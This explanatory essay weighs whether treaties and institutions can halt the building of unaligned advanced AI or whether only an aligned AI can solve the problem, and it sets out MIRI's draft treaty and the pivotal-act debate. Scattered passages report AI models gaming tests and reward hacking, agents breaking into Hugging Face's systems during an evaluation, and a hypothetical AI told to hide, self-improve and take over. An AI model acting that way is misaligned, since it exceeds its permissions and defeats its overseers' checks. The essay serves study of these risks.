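# Whether Human Coordination Can Restrain the Development of Unaligned Advanced AI

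## The question and the terms it uses

A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Several of them openly aim to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. No one yet knows how to make sure that such a system would do what its builders want. Some people who worry about this look to companies, laws and treaties to hold the builders back until someone solves the problem. Others doubt that such restraint would last or be enough, and expect the solution to come from an AI system trustworthy enough to help. Others combine the two views, with restraint providing time and AI doing much of the work of solving the problem.

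### Alignment, and how a builder can miss it

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, even when it could get away with doing otherwise. Most of the difficulty comes from that last condition, because good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if the model can tell the test from real use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and that they also exploit loopholes in the tests. An unaligned AI is one whose goals differ from the intended ones in ways that matter once it is powerful, though the same mismatch would be only a nuisance in a weak system.

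A company or government can end up with an unaligned AI without wanting one. An automated training process adjusts a modern model's weights, which are hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, until the outputs score well. No one can then set the model's goal by hand or say with certainty why it made a particular choice, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Suppose a company rewards a programming agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) whenever its code passes a set of checks. The agent may learn to write good code, but it may also learn to get past the checks by whatever means works. As long as both habits earn the same score, the training does not favour writing good code.

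Researchers call the dishonest habit reward hacking. In *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, describes it as one of the routes from training to misaligned goals. The panel's main case is the summer 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation.

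What this implies for superintelligence is less clear. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, argues that people lose control of an AI when its goals are misaligned, it is capable enough to act on them, and its surroundings give it the chance. Bengio judges that all three conditions were present in the summer of 2026. But the panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, which it defines as humans no longer being able to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Scher and colleagues go further. They note that developers have not managed to stop present models from reward hacking or lying to users, and conclude that the harder problems ahead will probably not be solved in time. This is an extrapolation,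 but a fairly natural one, since developers have strong commercial reasons to fix these faults and have tried.

As of December 2026, AI capability is well ahead of alignment. AI systems match or beat human experts on many technical problems whose answers are easy to check. They lag on open-ended work, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan think the gap is growing (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). No developer has a reliable method for keeping highly autonomous systems under control. The UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026, as quoted by the news outlet Rudaw, found "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions".

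### Who can build and who can release

A frontier company trains the most capable AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are the usual American examples, and Chinese companies follow some months behind. The group is small because frontier work requires so much compute. Compute means the chips and data centres used to train and run AI, and also the amount of calculation they perform. Frontier work takes thousands of specialised, expensive chips, so people who want to regulate it tend to start with the chips.

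States can also develop advanced AI, either directly or by backing companies, and they have their own motives for doing so. OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write in *People must remain in control of the future*, a November 2026 statement, that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. Only states can make and enforce a treaty, but they are also among the parties it would have to restrain.

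Releasing a model is a separate act from building it. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can change it or withdraw it. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone can run and alter it. Bengio and colleagues stress that this step is irreversible, since users can remove the safety protections and nobody can recall the copies. They also warn about the usual way of judging such releases, which is to ask only how much danger the new model adds to what is already available, because each increase may be small while the total keeps growing.

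### Why one party's restraint does little

If one frontier company stops, its rivals carry on, take its customers, and reach the dangerous system somewhat later than it would have. The company bears all the losses from stopping, and the world gains a few months. Scher and colleagues give rough estimates for countries. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next builder would probably catch up in a couple of years.

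Employees of leading AI companies describe the same bind in a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 of them had signed when Axios published *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The signatories wrote that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. According to the petition's wording in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*, the world lacks these tools today. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude, may also deter the companies from cooperating on safety even where the benefit is plain.

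In a prisoner's dilemma, the game named in the Axios headline, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The comparison fits the AI race only if winning is good for the winner. A builder who expected to lose control of its own AI would have much less to gain from building it first, so whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends partly on what the builders believe about alignment.

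Collective restraint can mean a halt, an enforced stop to the development of more capable AI, or pacing, which is deliberately slowing capability progress without stopping it. Pacing is a loose term, and the Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* criticizes it because it could cover many possible policies. One detailed version is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* presents this scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast. It recommends that the two countries agree on a "verified slowdown", a phrase quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026) preview of the scenario.

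The word "verified" matters because neither country would trust the other's promise. Verification means checking that a party to an agreement is doing what it promised. The hardest thing to detect is a covert project, which is AI development that a party hides from the agreement's inspectors. Inspectors have to find such a project early enough for the other party to act within the response window, the time between when the cheating begins and when it becomes decisive. An agreement can survive slow inspections if this window is three years long, but not if it is three months.

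### The two claims

The first claim is that human institutions can keep everyone from building or releasing unaligned advanced AI for as long as needed. "Everyone" includes the least careful company and the most secretive state, since one failure may be enough. "As long as needed" means until someone has solved alignment, which Scher and colleagues allow could take decades. When a company holds back a product for a month, or a legislature makes companies publish their safety plans, that is some evidence that institutions can act, but not yet evidence that they can spend twenty years restraining people who badly want to build or release such AI.

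The second claim, that only an aligned AI can solve alignment, can mean two different things.

They may mean that alignment research is too hard for humans to do without AI, or that there is too little time for them to do it alone. The hope then lies in automated alignment research, which AI systems largely carry out themselves. This seems to require an aligned AI to find out how to align one, so the usual proposal is to start with expert-level AI, which is about as capable as the best human experts. It might be easier to align than a superintelligence, or at least easier to supervise, and it could then work on aligning more capable systems. For this reason, some plans include a pause at that level.

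However, an AI able to do alignment research can probably also do research that makes AI more capable. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces their more capable successors. Axios reported that Anthropic, whose models already write most of its code, has warned that this may be near. Scher and colleagues think such a loop could produce AI far beyond human ability within months or a few years. Bengio and colleagues are more reserved, and regard a plateau, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration as all plausible between now and 2030.

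People may instead mean that humans cannot stop other builders without AI. Even if alignment research succeeds, one company's aligned AI does not by itself prevent a second company from building an unaligned one a year later. If treaties and laws cannot prevent it either, something else must. People who reason this way sometimes speak of a pivotal act, an action, taken with an AI's help, that prevents anyone else from building a destructive AI.

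This enforcement reading comes close to denying the first claim, because anyone who accepts it already thinks that human institutions will fail at the job unaided. The research reading is independent of the first claim. A treaty might hold for fifty years while human researchers made no progress, or they might solve the problem in five years and a company in a hurry might still build its system without using the solution. On the research reading, then, the two claims can be true or false in four combinations, and each suggests something different about when to build.

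| | Humans can solve alignment without AI | Humans need AI to solve alignment |
|---|---|---|
| **Institutions can hold the builders back** | Halt now, and build only when the research is done. | Build up to expert-level AI, pause there, and go further once it has helped to solve alignment. |
| **Institutions cannot hold them back** | The least careful builder sets the deadline, and human researchers must beat it. | The most careful builder should reach useful AI first, and soon, and put it to work on alignment and on stopping the rest. |

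The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues belongs in the top left. It would stop capability progress before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research, so alignment work during the halt would have to rely on human researchers and roughly the AI available when the halt began.

Both questions are matters of degree. Institutions might hold for eight years and then give way, and AI might shorten the research without being indispensable to it. In practice, the restraint has to outlast the research, so a ten-year agreement succeeds if alignment takes eight years and fails if it takes thirty. Whether restraint can last "as long as needed" therefore depends on both how long a treaty can last and how hard alignment is, though these are separate facts and evidence about one is hardly evidence about the other. If humans could never solve alignment alone, a halt that also prevented AI from doing the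 research would have to be permanent.

### Those who reject the framing

Some researchers think this way of dividing up the problem gives too much weight to AI capability. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out an early form of the objection in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where they compared AI to electricity and the internet rather than treating it as something like a separate species. In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues restated the position for a world of much stronger systems. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously, but they think AI will transform society only as fast as people and organisations can change. A new drug still has to go through clinical trials, however fast an AI designed it. They think many AI chief executives and some of the industry's strongest critics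 wrongly assume that a superintelligence would overcome such bottlenecks. They want a broad set of defences that includes alignment but centres on resilience, which is a society's capacity to absorb shocks and recover from them.

They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they are closer to the doubters on the first claim, though they think it matters less. Their argument is strongest where AI can have an effect only after a hospital or a court has changed how it works. It is weaker for an agent that acts through computer networks and needs nobody to adopt it. Resilience is also largely untried as a defence, and Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well most such measures work against harms from AI.

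## The case that human institutions can stop the builders

The most detailed case for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research nonprofit. Two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence made with anything like present techniques would kill everyone, including its makers. In the book's online *Resources for Chapter 13*, they conclude that the only real path forward is to ban advanced AI development worldwide for a long time. Scher and colleagues of MIRI's governance team have drafted a treaty that details how such a ban would work.

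These are some of the most pessimistic people in the field about alignment, yet they are fairly hopeful about diplomacy. They think that agreeing by treaty not to build something, though not easy, is a far more ordinary task than making a superintelligence want the right things, and that governments have done it before.

### Why a ban might be easier than alignment

Governments already restrict many technologies. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, Yudkowsky and Soares list uranium enrichment, new drugs and housing, and note that every American state makes hairdressers pass a licensing exam. They dislike much of this regulation, and believe the US drug regulator kills more people by delaying medicines than it saves by blocking bad ones. They cite these examples only to show that governments can obstruct things. The examples support that claim for a single country, but hairdressing licences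 are weak evidence about whether two rival powers can hold each other to a ban.

AI development is also easy to obstruct at present. According to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, only a few firms can make advanced AI chips, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, and they depend on a machine that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Each machine weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Even an advanced country would probably need more than a decade to copy this supply chain, although China has begun to build its own. The data centres that hold the chips use as much electricity as small cities, which makes them hard to hide. Skilled people are scarce too. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 research staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work.

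Governments also share an interest in survival. Yudkowsky and Soares think a government that understood the danger would not want to cheat. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* points out that even North Korea, which broke international law to get nuclear weapons, has not used them, because nobody wins a nuclear war. Governments don't have to agree on whose values a superintelligence should have, or on whether anyone should ever build one. They only have to agree, as *Aligned to whom?* puts it, that building it now would kill them.

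Whether leaders would agree to a halt depends a lot on how certain they are that superintelligence would be catastrophic. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some state might well gamble if superintelligence seemed to offer a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, but they say these are not the real odds. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction should be enough to make governments agree to a halt. Perhaps it should, but a leader who puts the risk at 10 percent has a reason to sign and may also have a reason to cheat, so a treaty among such leaders would need strong enforcement.

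### The draft treaty, step by step

The US and China would lead the coalition. Its Executive Council would begin with only those two members and act by consensus, so either could block a decision. Below it, a technical body would keep the chip registers, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency its director could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. An earlier version on the book's website, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, gave every member country a vote in a general conference and set up a fifteen-member council that decided mostly by majority. Scher and colleagues chose the narrower design because no agreement can work without the US and China, and because a small council can change the rules faster.

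The treaty uses the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, in a training run as a stand-in for the model's abilities, which nobody can reliably predict before training. Members would ban every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to report the run beforehand, open its code and data to inspection, use only techniques from an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Below 10²², anyone could train freely. A separate limit of 10²³ would apply to further training of existing models, because nobody can recall open-weight models once they are released.

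These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the compute limit. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below the frontier because better algorithms keep letting developers do more with the same amount of compute.

To enforce the limits, members would have to watch the chips. The treaty counts them in H100s, an Nvidia chip that cost around $30,000 in 2025. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of these, which together cost about $500,000, would have to sit in a declared and monitored facility. The number comes from simple arithmetic. Under favourable conditions one H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so 16 of them perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶. They would reach 10²² in a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Larger clusters get there much sooner, so inspectors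 would start with those. Scher and colleagues give these estimates:

| Cluster size (in H100s) | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for registering the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |

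Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work, and large data centres could stay where they are. Members would track new chips from the factory onwards and refuse to sell them to countries outside the treaty, and they could also cap yearly production. The legal text gives countries 120 days to gather every covered cluster, but the plan in the appendix allows two years for the smallest. Two years seems more realistic, because Scher and colleagues admit that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

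Inspectors would also use cameras, power readings and repeat runs of declared work to try to confirm that a data centre was running existing models and not training new ones. Operators would have to switch off any chips that nobody could check. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, most people would notice little, except that ChatGPT would change less often.

Limits on chips alone would fail, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. The treaty therefore also restricts research into better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training across many small sites, more efficient AI chips, and better ways to manufacture them. Members could not fund, publish or teach prohibited work, but work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. Each country would set up an agency to penalise violations. American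 and Chinese officials could interview researchers, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and defend it only as necessary in this case.

A member that suspected a hidden project could request a challenge inspection of the site. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and would face at most 20 such inspections a year. Informants would get legal protection and asylum abroad. But every challenge inspection would need the consensus of the Council, and the US and China both sit on it, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory. The fifteen-member council in the earlier draft could have approved an inspection by majority. Under the later draft, the two countries would have to rely heavily on their own intelligence services to catch each other.

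Countries outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment, which gives them a reason to join. If a country or company went ahead anyway, members would normally begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, any member could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage, chip seizures, and military strikes on AI hardware. That member would have to publish its reasons, keep the action proportionate, and stop once the threat was gone. The other members would promise not to retaliate. Under the draft, members would presume that any unauthorised training above the limits is aimed at superintelligence, so a country could become a target without being close to building it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enforcement could even mean war with a determined country. The threat of force would presumably deter a small state more than the US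 or China, which both have nuclear weapons.

A member could leave the treaty with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. It could still face Protective Actions after leaving. The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions when alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems, experts agree that the methods would work on a superintelligence, strong controls against misuse exist, and a globally monitored project is ready to proceed with caution. They leave the details open, and under the consensus rule the US and China would both have to agree that the evidence was good enough.

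### What the halt would cost

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks of their proposal. The world would go without useful AI systems that nobody had yet built, and the US would give up its technological lead. Inspections might leak secrets, and companies and financial markets would lose money. Yudkowsky and Soares would reduce the first drawback by exempting medical AI, provided it stays narrow.

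The plan also gets weaker with delay. Scher and colleagues judged in November 2025 that the treaty would be enough if it started then. They assumed that running existing models could not do much to advance AI research, so inspectors mainly had to watch for new training. That assumption looks doubtful now that Anthropic's models write most of the company's code. A halt that began in December 2026 might also have to control how people use existing models, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more invasive and perhaps impossible to verify. Waiting for a clearer sign of danger would make this worse. On If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares reject waiting because nobody knows where the critical thresholds are.

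*Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* proposes the stricter plan of destroying AI chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues think a country that then broke the treaty might take a decade or more to build the hardware it needed, giving others much longer to react. They still prefer monitoring because it would let people keep using existing AI.

### What to do with the time

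A halt does not solve alignment, and its supporters do not expect it to last forever. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that researchers would probably find a much cheaper way to build AI eventually, or someone would get round the ban. The two would not want a permanent halt anyway, because they hope humanity's descendants will explore the stars.

*Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely* argues that gathering today's researchers in one international institute would probably achieve little. It compares this to a collaboration of alchemists, who could no more turn lead into gold together than separately. It argues that present researchers cannot reliably tell a real solution from one that merely sounds good, and that a failed attempt at superintelligence would leave nobody to try again.

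Yudkowsky and Soares's favoured proposal is to make researchers smarter. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they argue that Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence, and that people a step or two beyond him might learn to notice their own wishful thinking before events proved them wrong. Such people would also have ordinary human motives, which no one can promise of an AI given the same job. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* collects work on possible methods, including embryo selection, gene editing in adults, and brain–computer interfaces. Yudkowsky and Soares call it very uncertain whether the plan would work, and want humanity to try other approaches alongside it.

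The blogger tsvibt (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, supports human intelligence amplification (HIA) with an argument adapted from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk of extinction, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the safest one, so more intelligence would probably reduce the risk. The argument does not show how large the benefit would be or how soon it would arrive. Cleverer people could also build dangerous AI faster, which is a good reason to put the halt first.

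Enhancement would be slow. A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* points out that an enhanced child born today would not be an active researcher for at least 20 to 25 years. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that enhancement cannot win a race against the AI companies, so they want to stop the race. If the enhanced researchers began work after 25 years and needed another 20, governments would have to keep the treaty in force for 45 years. Yudkowsky and Soares write that eighty years "might well be enough". Gene editing in adults would be quicker, if it works.

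A long halt could also be hard to end. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* warns that developers would have unused compute, so capabilities could jump almost immediately once the ban was lifted. Fear of this jump might keep the ban in place indefinitely. The treaty's cap on chip production would help limit the jump, although Scher and colleagues propose it to stop countries from stockpiling chips and then withdrawing.

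### The missing political will

Scher and colleagues concede that neither the US nor China was worried enough in 2025 to agree to any of this. Malo Bourgon of MIRI likewise told Canadian MPs, "We certainly don't have the political will", in testimony published on openparliament.ca. He asked them instead to build an off-switch, meaning the technical, legal and institutional ability to halt AI development if governments later decide to.

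Scher and colleagues also suggest introducing the limits in stages. The US and China could begin with joint declarations, then tell each other about their data centres and largest training runs, then test ways of checking chips, and adopt the limits last. Campaigners are meanwhile trying to create public demand for a treaty. *Conditional Kickstarter for the "Don't Build It" March* describes a pledge to march for one in Washington. The pledge takes effect only if 100,000 people sign it.

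The main reply, though, is that leaders would act if they understood the threat. This is hard to test, since its defenders can always say that a government that refuses has not understood. It also makes the treaty depend on winning a scientific argument. By Scher and colleagues' own account, many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 percent, well short of the near-certainty in the book. Still, a frightening incident could change minds quickly, and a government that then wanted to act would be better off with a plan already drafted. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue on If Anyone Builds It that there may be warning shots, but that using them requires preparation now.

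### Whether the regime could become oppressive

Some people object to a halt because they do not believe in the danger. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* sets these objections aside and looks for ones that would still matter even if unrestrained AI development would kill or disempower everyone. One is the fear of oppression. A regime that tracks chips, monitors data centres and decides what scientists may study could serve other purposes, and Scher and colleagues admit that it opens some paths to authoritarian rule.

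Supporters of the treaty reply that the present course is more dangerous than a treaty. If a company built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. Supporters propose to limit the treaty's risks through narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and that nuclear treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. They also argue that this ban would bind governments as well as companies.

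The comparison with one to ten people works only if someone can align a superintelligence. If nobody can, as the book argues, the company's leaders would die with everyone else, and the choice is between extinction and some risk of oppression. This makes the case for the halt even stronger, but only for someone who accepts the book's view of alignment.

The history of arms control partly supports this worry. *Who watches the watchers*, an essay on that history, finds that oversight grew faster than the right to contest it. It describes the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as an unequal bargain, in which countries without nuclear weapons had to accept inspections while powerful countries kept their arsenals exempt from the same scrutiny. MIRI's draft has some of the same imbalance. Two governments hold the vetoes and can block challenge inspections of themselves, while the other members are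 bound by limits they cannot vote on.

The regime's effect on ordinary life would probably depend on how long it lasted. At first it would directly affect few people, because hardly any individual owns 16 H100s and the researchers with the relevant skills number in the thousands or tens of thousands. But the compute needed to train a model of given ability has been falling about threefold a year. If that continued despite the research ban, dangerous training would eventually fit on consumer computers. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to do so. The research ban would have to work for decades to spare ordinary people that kind of surveillance.

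## The case that only an aligned AI can solve the problem

Yudkowsky now favours a halt, but in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) he treated halting a dangerous technology as practically impossible, and hoped that a careful team would build a safe AI before anyone built a dangerous one. The enforcement argument, that only an aligned AI can stop the other builders, grew out of this view. Researchers at AI companies later developed the research argument, that humans need AI's help to solve alignment.

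### Why someone would have to stop every other builder

Yudkowsky sorts strategies by how many people must cooperate. One well-funded team can carry out a local strategy. A majoritarian strategy, such as a law requiring researchers to report their safety methods, needs most people to comply and works only if a lone defector cannot cause a global catastrophe. A unanimous strategy fails if anyone defects. Yudkowsky thought a halt usually needs unanimity, which he considered impossible.

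The chapter compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck in which the ace of clubs is a hostile superintelligence. Anyone who keeps dealing will eventually turn it up. A team that deliberately keeps its own AI weak does not prevent this, because the other teams keep dealing.

Yudkowsky's proposed solution relied on a first-mover effect. If an AI's intelligence jumps sharply once it crosses some threshold, the first AI to cross it may decide the future for everyone, so one team has to get alignment right only once. He called such jumps likely. If AI improves gradually instead, and several companies stay within months of each other, being first gives a company much less power over the rest.

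An AI that could stop every other AI developer would be close to what Bostrom (2005) calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its territory, such as taxation. Bostrom argues that a singleton could solve problems, including arms races, that many independent powers may be unable to solve. But if it turned bad, the whole civilisation would too. There would be no neighbours to overtake it, take in its refugees or give reformers a model to copy, and it might last forever.

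Bostrom thinks that a singleton will more likely than not form eventually. It could be an AI, but a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or even a moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else would also count. The argument therefore supports some kind of central power but leaves open whether humans could supply it.

Alexander (2014) goes further in *Meditations on Moloch*, concluding that competition will erode all human values unless someone installs a "Gardener" over the entire universe, and that superintelligence puts this within reach. Moloch, a god to whom people sacrificed children, stands for competition that makes everyone give up something they value to keep up. *Moloch*, a reader's notes on the essay, describes the typical result: everyone keeps the same relative position and ends up worse off. For example, if every AI company cuts a month of safety testing to launch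 before its rivals, they all launch in the same order as before, but with less testing.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that this is too pessimistic about human coordination. One of its examples is the dollar auction, in which the highest bidder wins a banknote but the runner-up also has to pay. Both keep bidding to avoid losing what they have already offered, and they can end up paying more than the note is worth. Nintil points out that one person can end the game by explaining the trap, or by signing an enforceable contract to outbid anyone who joins in. But such a contract needs a court to enforce it, and the US and China do not share one, so Nintil's reply is weaker for rival states than for companies in one country.

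### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) uses these ideas to place a demand on whoever first builds AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a human's). Because chips are everywhere and knowledge of algorithms keeps spreading, Yudkowsky expects five other builders to be able to destroy the world two years after the leading builder can. The essay argues that even if all the powerful builders held back together, weaker ones would gain the same ability later. It allows one exception, a complete worldwide stop to progress in both computer hardware and software.

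A harmless AI does not solve this problem. *AGI Ruin* compares it to a sponge, which is also very safe but does not stop another company from destroying the world six months later. While only a few builders have AGI, one of them must therefore use it for a pivotal act, meaning one that prevents anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky's usual example is sending nanomachines to find and burn all GPUs, the chips that train AI. *AGI Ruin* doesn't recommend this. It uses the example as a slight overestimate of how powerful the AI would have to be, because the real candidates are too politically unacceptable to discuss.

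Yudkowsky also denies that anyone could stop all the other builders with an AI too weak to be dangerous. If people could do this with plans they already understand, they could do it today. They can't, because the other builders are about as capable as they are and don't want to be stopped. The AI would have to find plans that humans could not, and humans could not check all the consequences of those plans before carrying them out. They would have to trust an AI capable enough that a mistake could kill everyone. *AGI Ruin* sets a low standard for success, a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. It argues that humanity could meet this standard with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but is not on course to meet it in time and on the first try.

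Put as premises, the enforcement argument runs:

1. Once one party can build AI that could destroy the world, many others will soon be able to.
2. Unless something stops them, at least one of them will build it unaligned.
3. Human institutions cannot stop all of them for as long as needed. *(The weakest premise.)*
4. AI that is too weak to be dangerous cannot stop them either.
5. A powerful aligned AI could stop them.

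So lasting safety needs a powerful aligned AI.

Premise 3 is the weakest because it predicts that every treaty and law will fail, over decades in which a great deal could change. Yudkowsky no longer treats it as settled. MIRI has drafted a treaty that restricts both chips and research into better methods, in an attempt to bring about the exception that *AGI Ruin* allowed. Yudkowsky and Soares still accept a milder version of the premise, since they expect someone to get around any ban eventually. On that version, treaties and laws only have to work until someone can build an aligned AI.

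The argument also has a gap between premises 3 and 4, because institutions and weak AI might each fail alone but succeed together. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts", in which many people and AI systems each make the world somewhat safer. AI could help secure computer networks, watch for rogue AI, design ways to monitor chips, and find terms that rival governments would accept. This help could make a treaty much easier to enforce, and it wouldn't require an AI that could melt every chip in the world.

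### Why planning a pivotal act could make the race worse

The AI researcher Andrew Critch accepts much of the enforcement argument. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if one team builds it safely while the world lets every other project continue, one of those projects will probably build it unsafely. But he denies that the first team should therefore use its AI to destroy its rivals' hardware. He argues that a company will probably develop AI abilities that surprise people well before it has AGI. The company can demonstrate these abilities to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and they can then help regulate everyone.

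Critch also thinks that merely intending a pivotal act does harm. A company that plans to hack or sabotage its competitors needs employees who will tolerate hostility towards the rest of the world. Other institutions will not want to work with it, and as it grows, its own staff will start to suspect one another of disloyalty. If it does get a powerful AI, it will feel pressure to use it before anyone can interfere. Rivals will hear of the plan from people who leave, and will fear for their own safety. That gives them more reason to hurry and take risks, which speeds up the race the plan was meant to end.

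Critch agrees that humanity should have ways to disable AI hardware in an emergency, for instance if an irresponsible country is developing AGI unsafely, but he does not want AI companies to prepare them. MIRI's draft treaty takes a roughly similar approach, reserving sabotage and strikes on hardware for member states. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch's follow-up essay, proposes that many people and institutions change humanity's course through many separate acts. This takes more coordination than a single act but may involve less extreme risks.

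Defenders of the pivotal act reply that "humanity should do this" is not a plan. They would leave the job to the United Nations if they knew how to make it care. They often concede that a pivotal act would probably fail, but think regulation is even less likely to succeed. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether evidence of danger can persuade governments to act. In 2022 both sides mostly had to guess. The Hugging Face break-in of 2026 was the kind of evidence Critch had in mind, though nobody staged it as a demonstration. The defenders' reply does not address Critch's point about intentions, because even a plan that will probably fail can frighten rivals into hurrying.

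### Aligned AI in many hands

The alignment researcher Seth Herd thinks people may well solve the technical problem of alignment, but asks whether they would die anyway. Herd expects the first AGIs to follow their operators' instructions, because this is probably easier than giving an AI good values of its own and because the people in charge of such projects tend to like power. Such an AI is aligned in the usual sense, since it does what its users intend, but some users have terrible intentions.

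Herd doubts that the owners of the first AGI would stop everyone else. If AI improves gradually, they would have no nanomachines for melting chips. They would have to hack the existing projects and then watch the whole world for new ones, and this might fail or lead to nuclear war. They might also be too afraid to try. If they didn't stop the others, more and more people would own AIs capable of recursive self-improvement, until one owner told an AI to hide, improve itself and take over. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma with a growing number of players and only one round, because whoever attacks first wins and nobody can punish them afterwards.

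There is some tension in this picture. Winning would include stopping everyone else, so if the first attacker wins, a pivotal act must be possible. One answer is that a pivotal act can be possible but so bloody that decent people put it off, leaving it to the worst people. Other critics doubt that attackers have such an advantage in most fields, though some make an exception for biological weapons. Herd takes a little comfort from the world's survival with nine nuclear-armed states, and thinks it could also survive for a time, but not indefinitely, with a handful of governments that each control a superintelligence.

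A supporter of the enforcement argument can accept nearly all of this. Herd's scenario is roughly what Yudkowsky expects if nobody carries out a pivotal act, and it is the reason for wanting one. More hopeful people reply that everyone in the scenario would have superhuman advice from AI. An AI could warn its owner that an all-out contest would end in disaster, and work out a bargain that left each side better off. Such advice would help people who had misjudged their own interests, but it would not help much if striking first really was the best option for each of them.

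Herd ends up hoping for a coordinated halt. The first people to talk with a superhuman AI might see the danger and declare a worldwide moratorium on building more. They could use their own AI to enforce it with minimal force, and share the benefits so that other governments accept the moratorium. In this scenario, humans still have to agree among themselves even after they have an aligned AI.

### Why humans might need AI to do the research

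Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote the best-known early version of the research argument, *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022). Because humans may be unable to solve alignment completely, the paper proposes a smaller goal, an AI aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable AI. In business, a minimal viable product is the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use.

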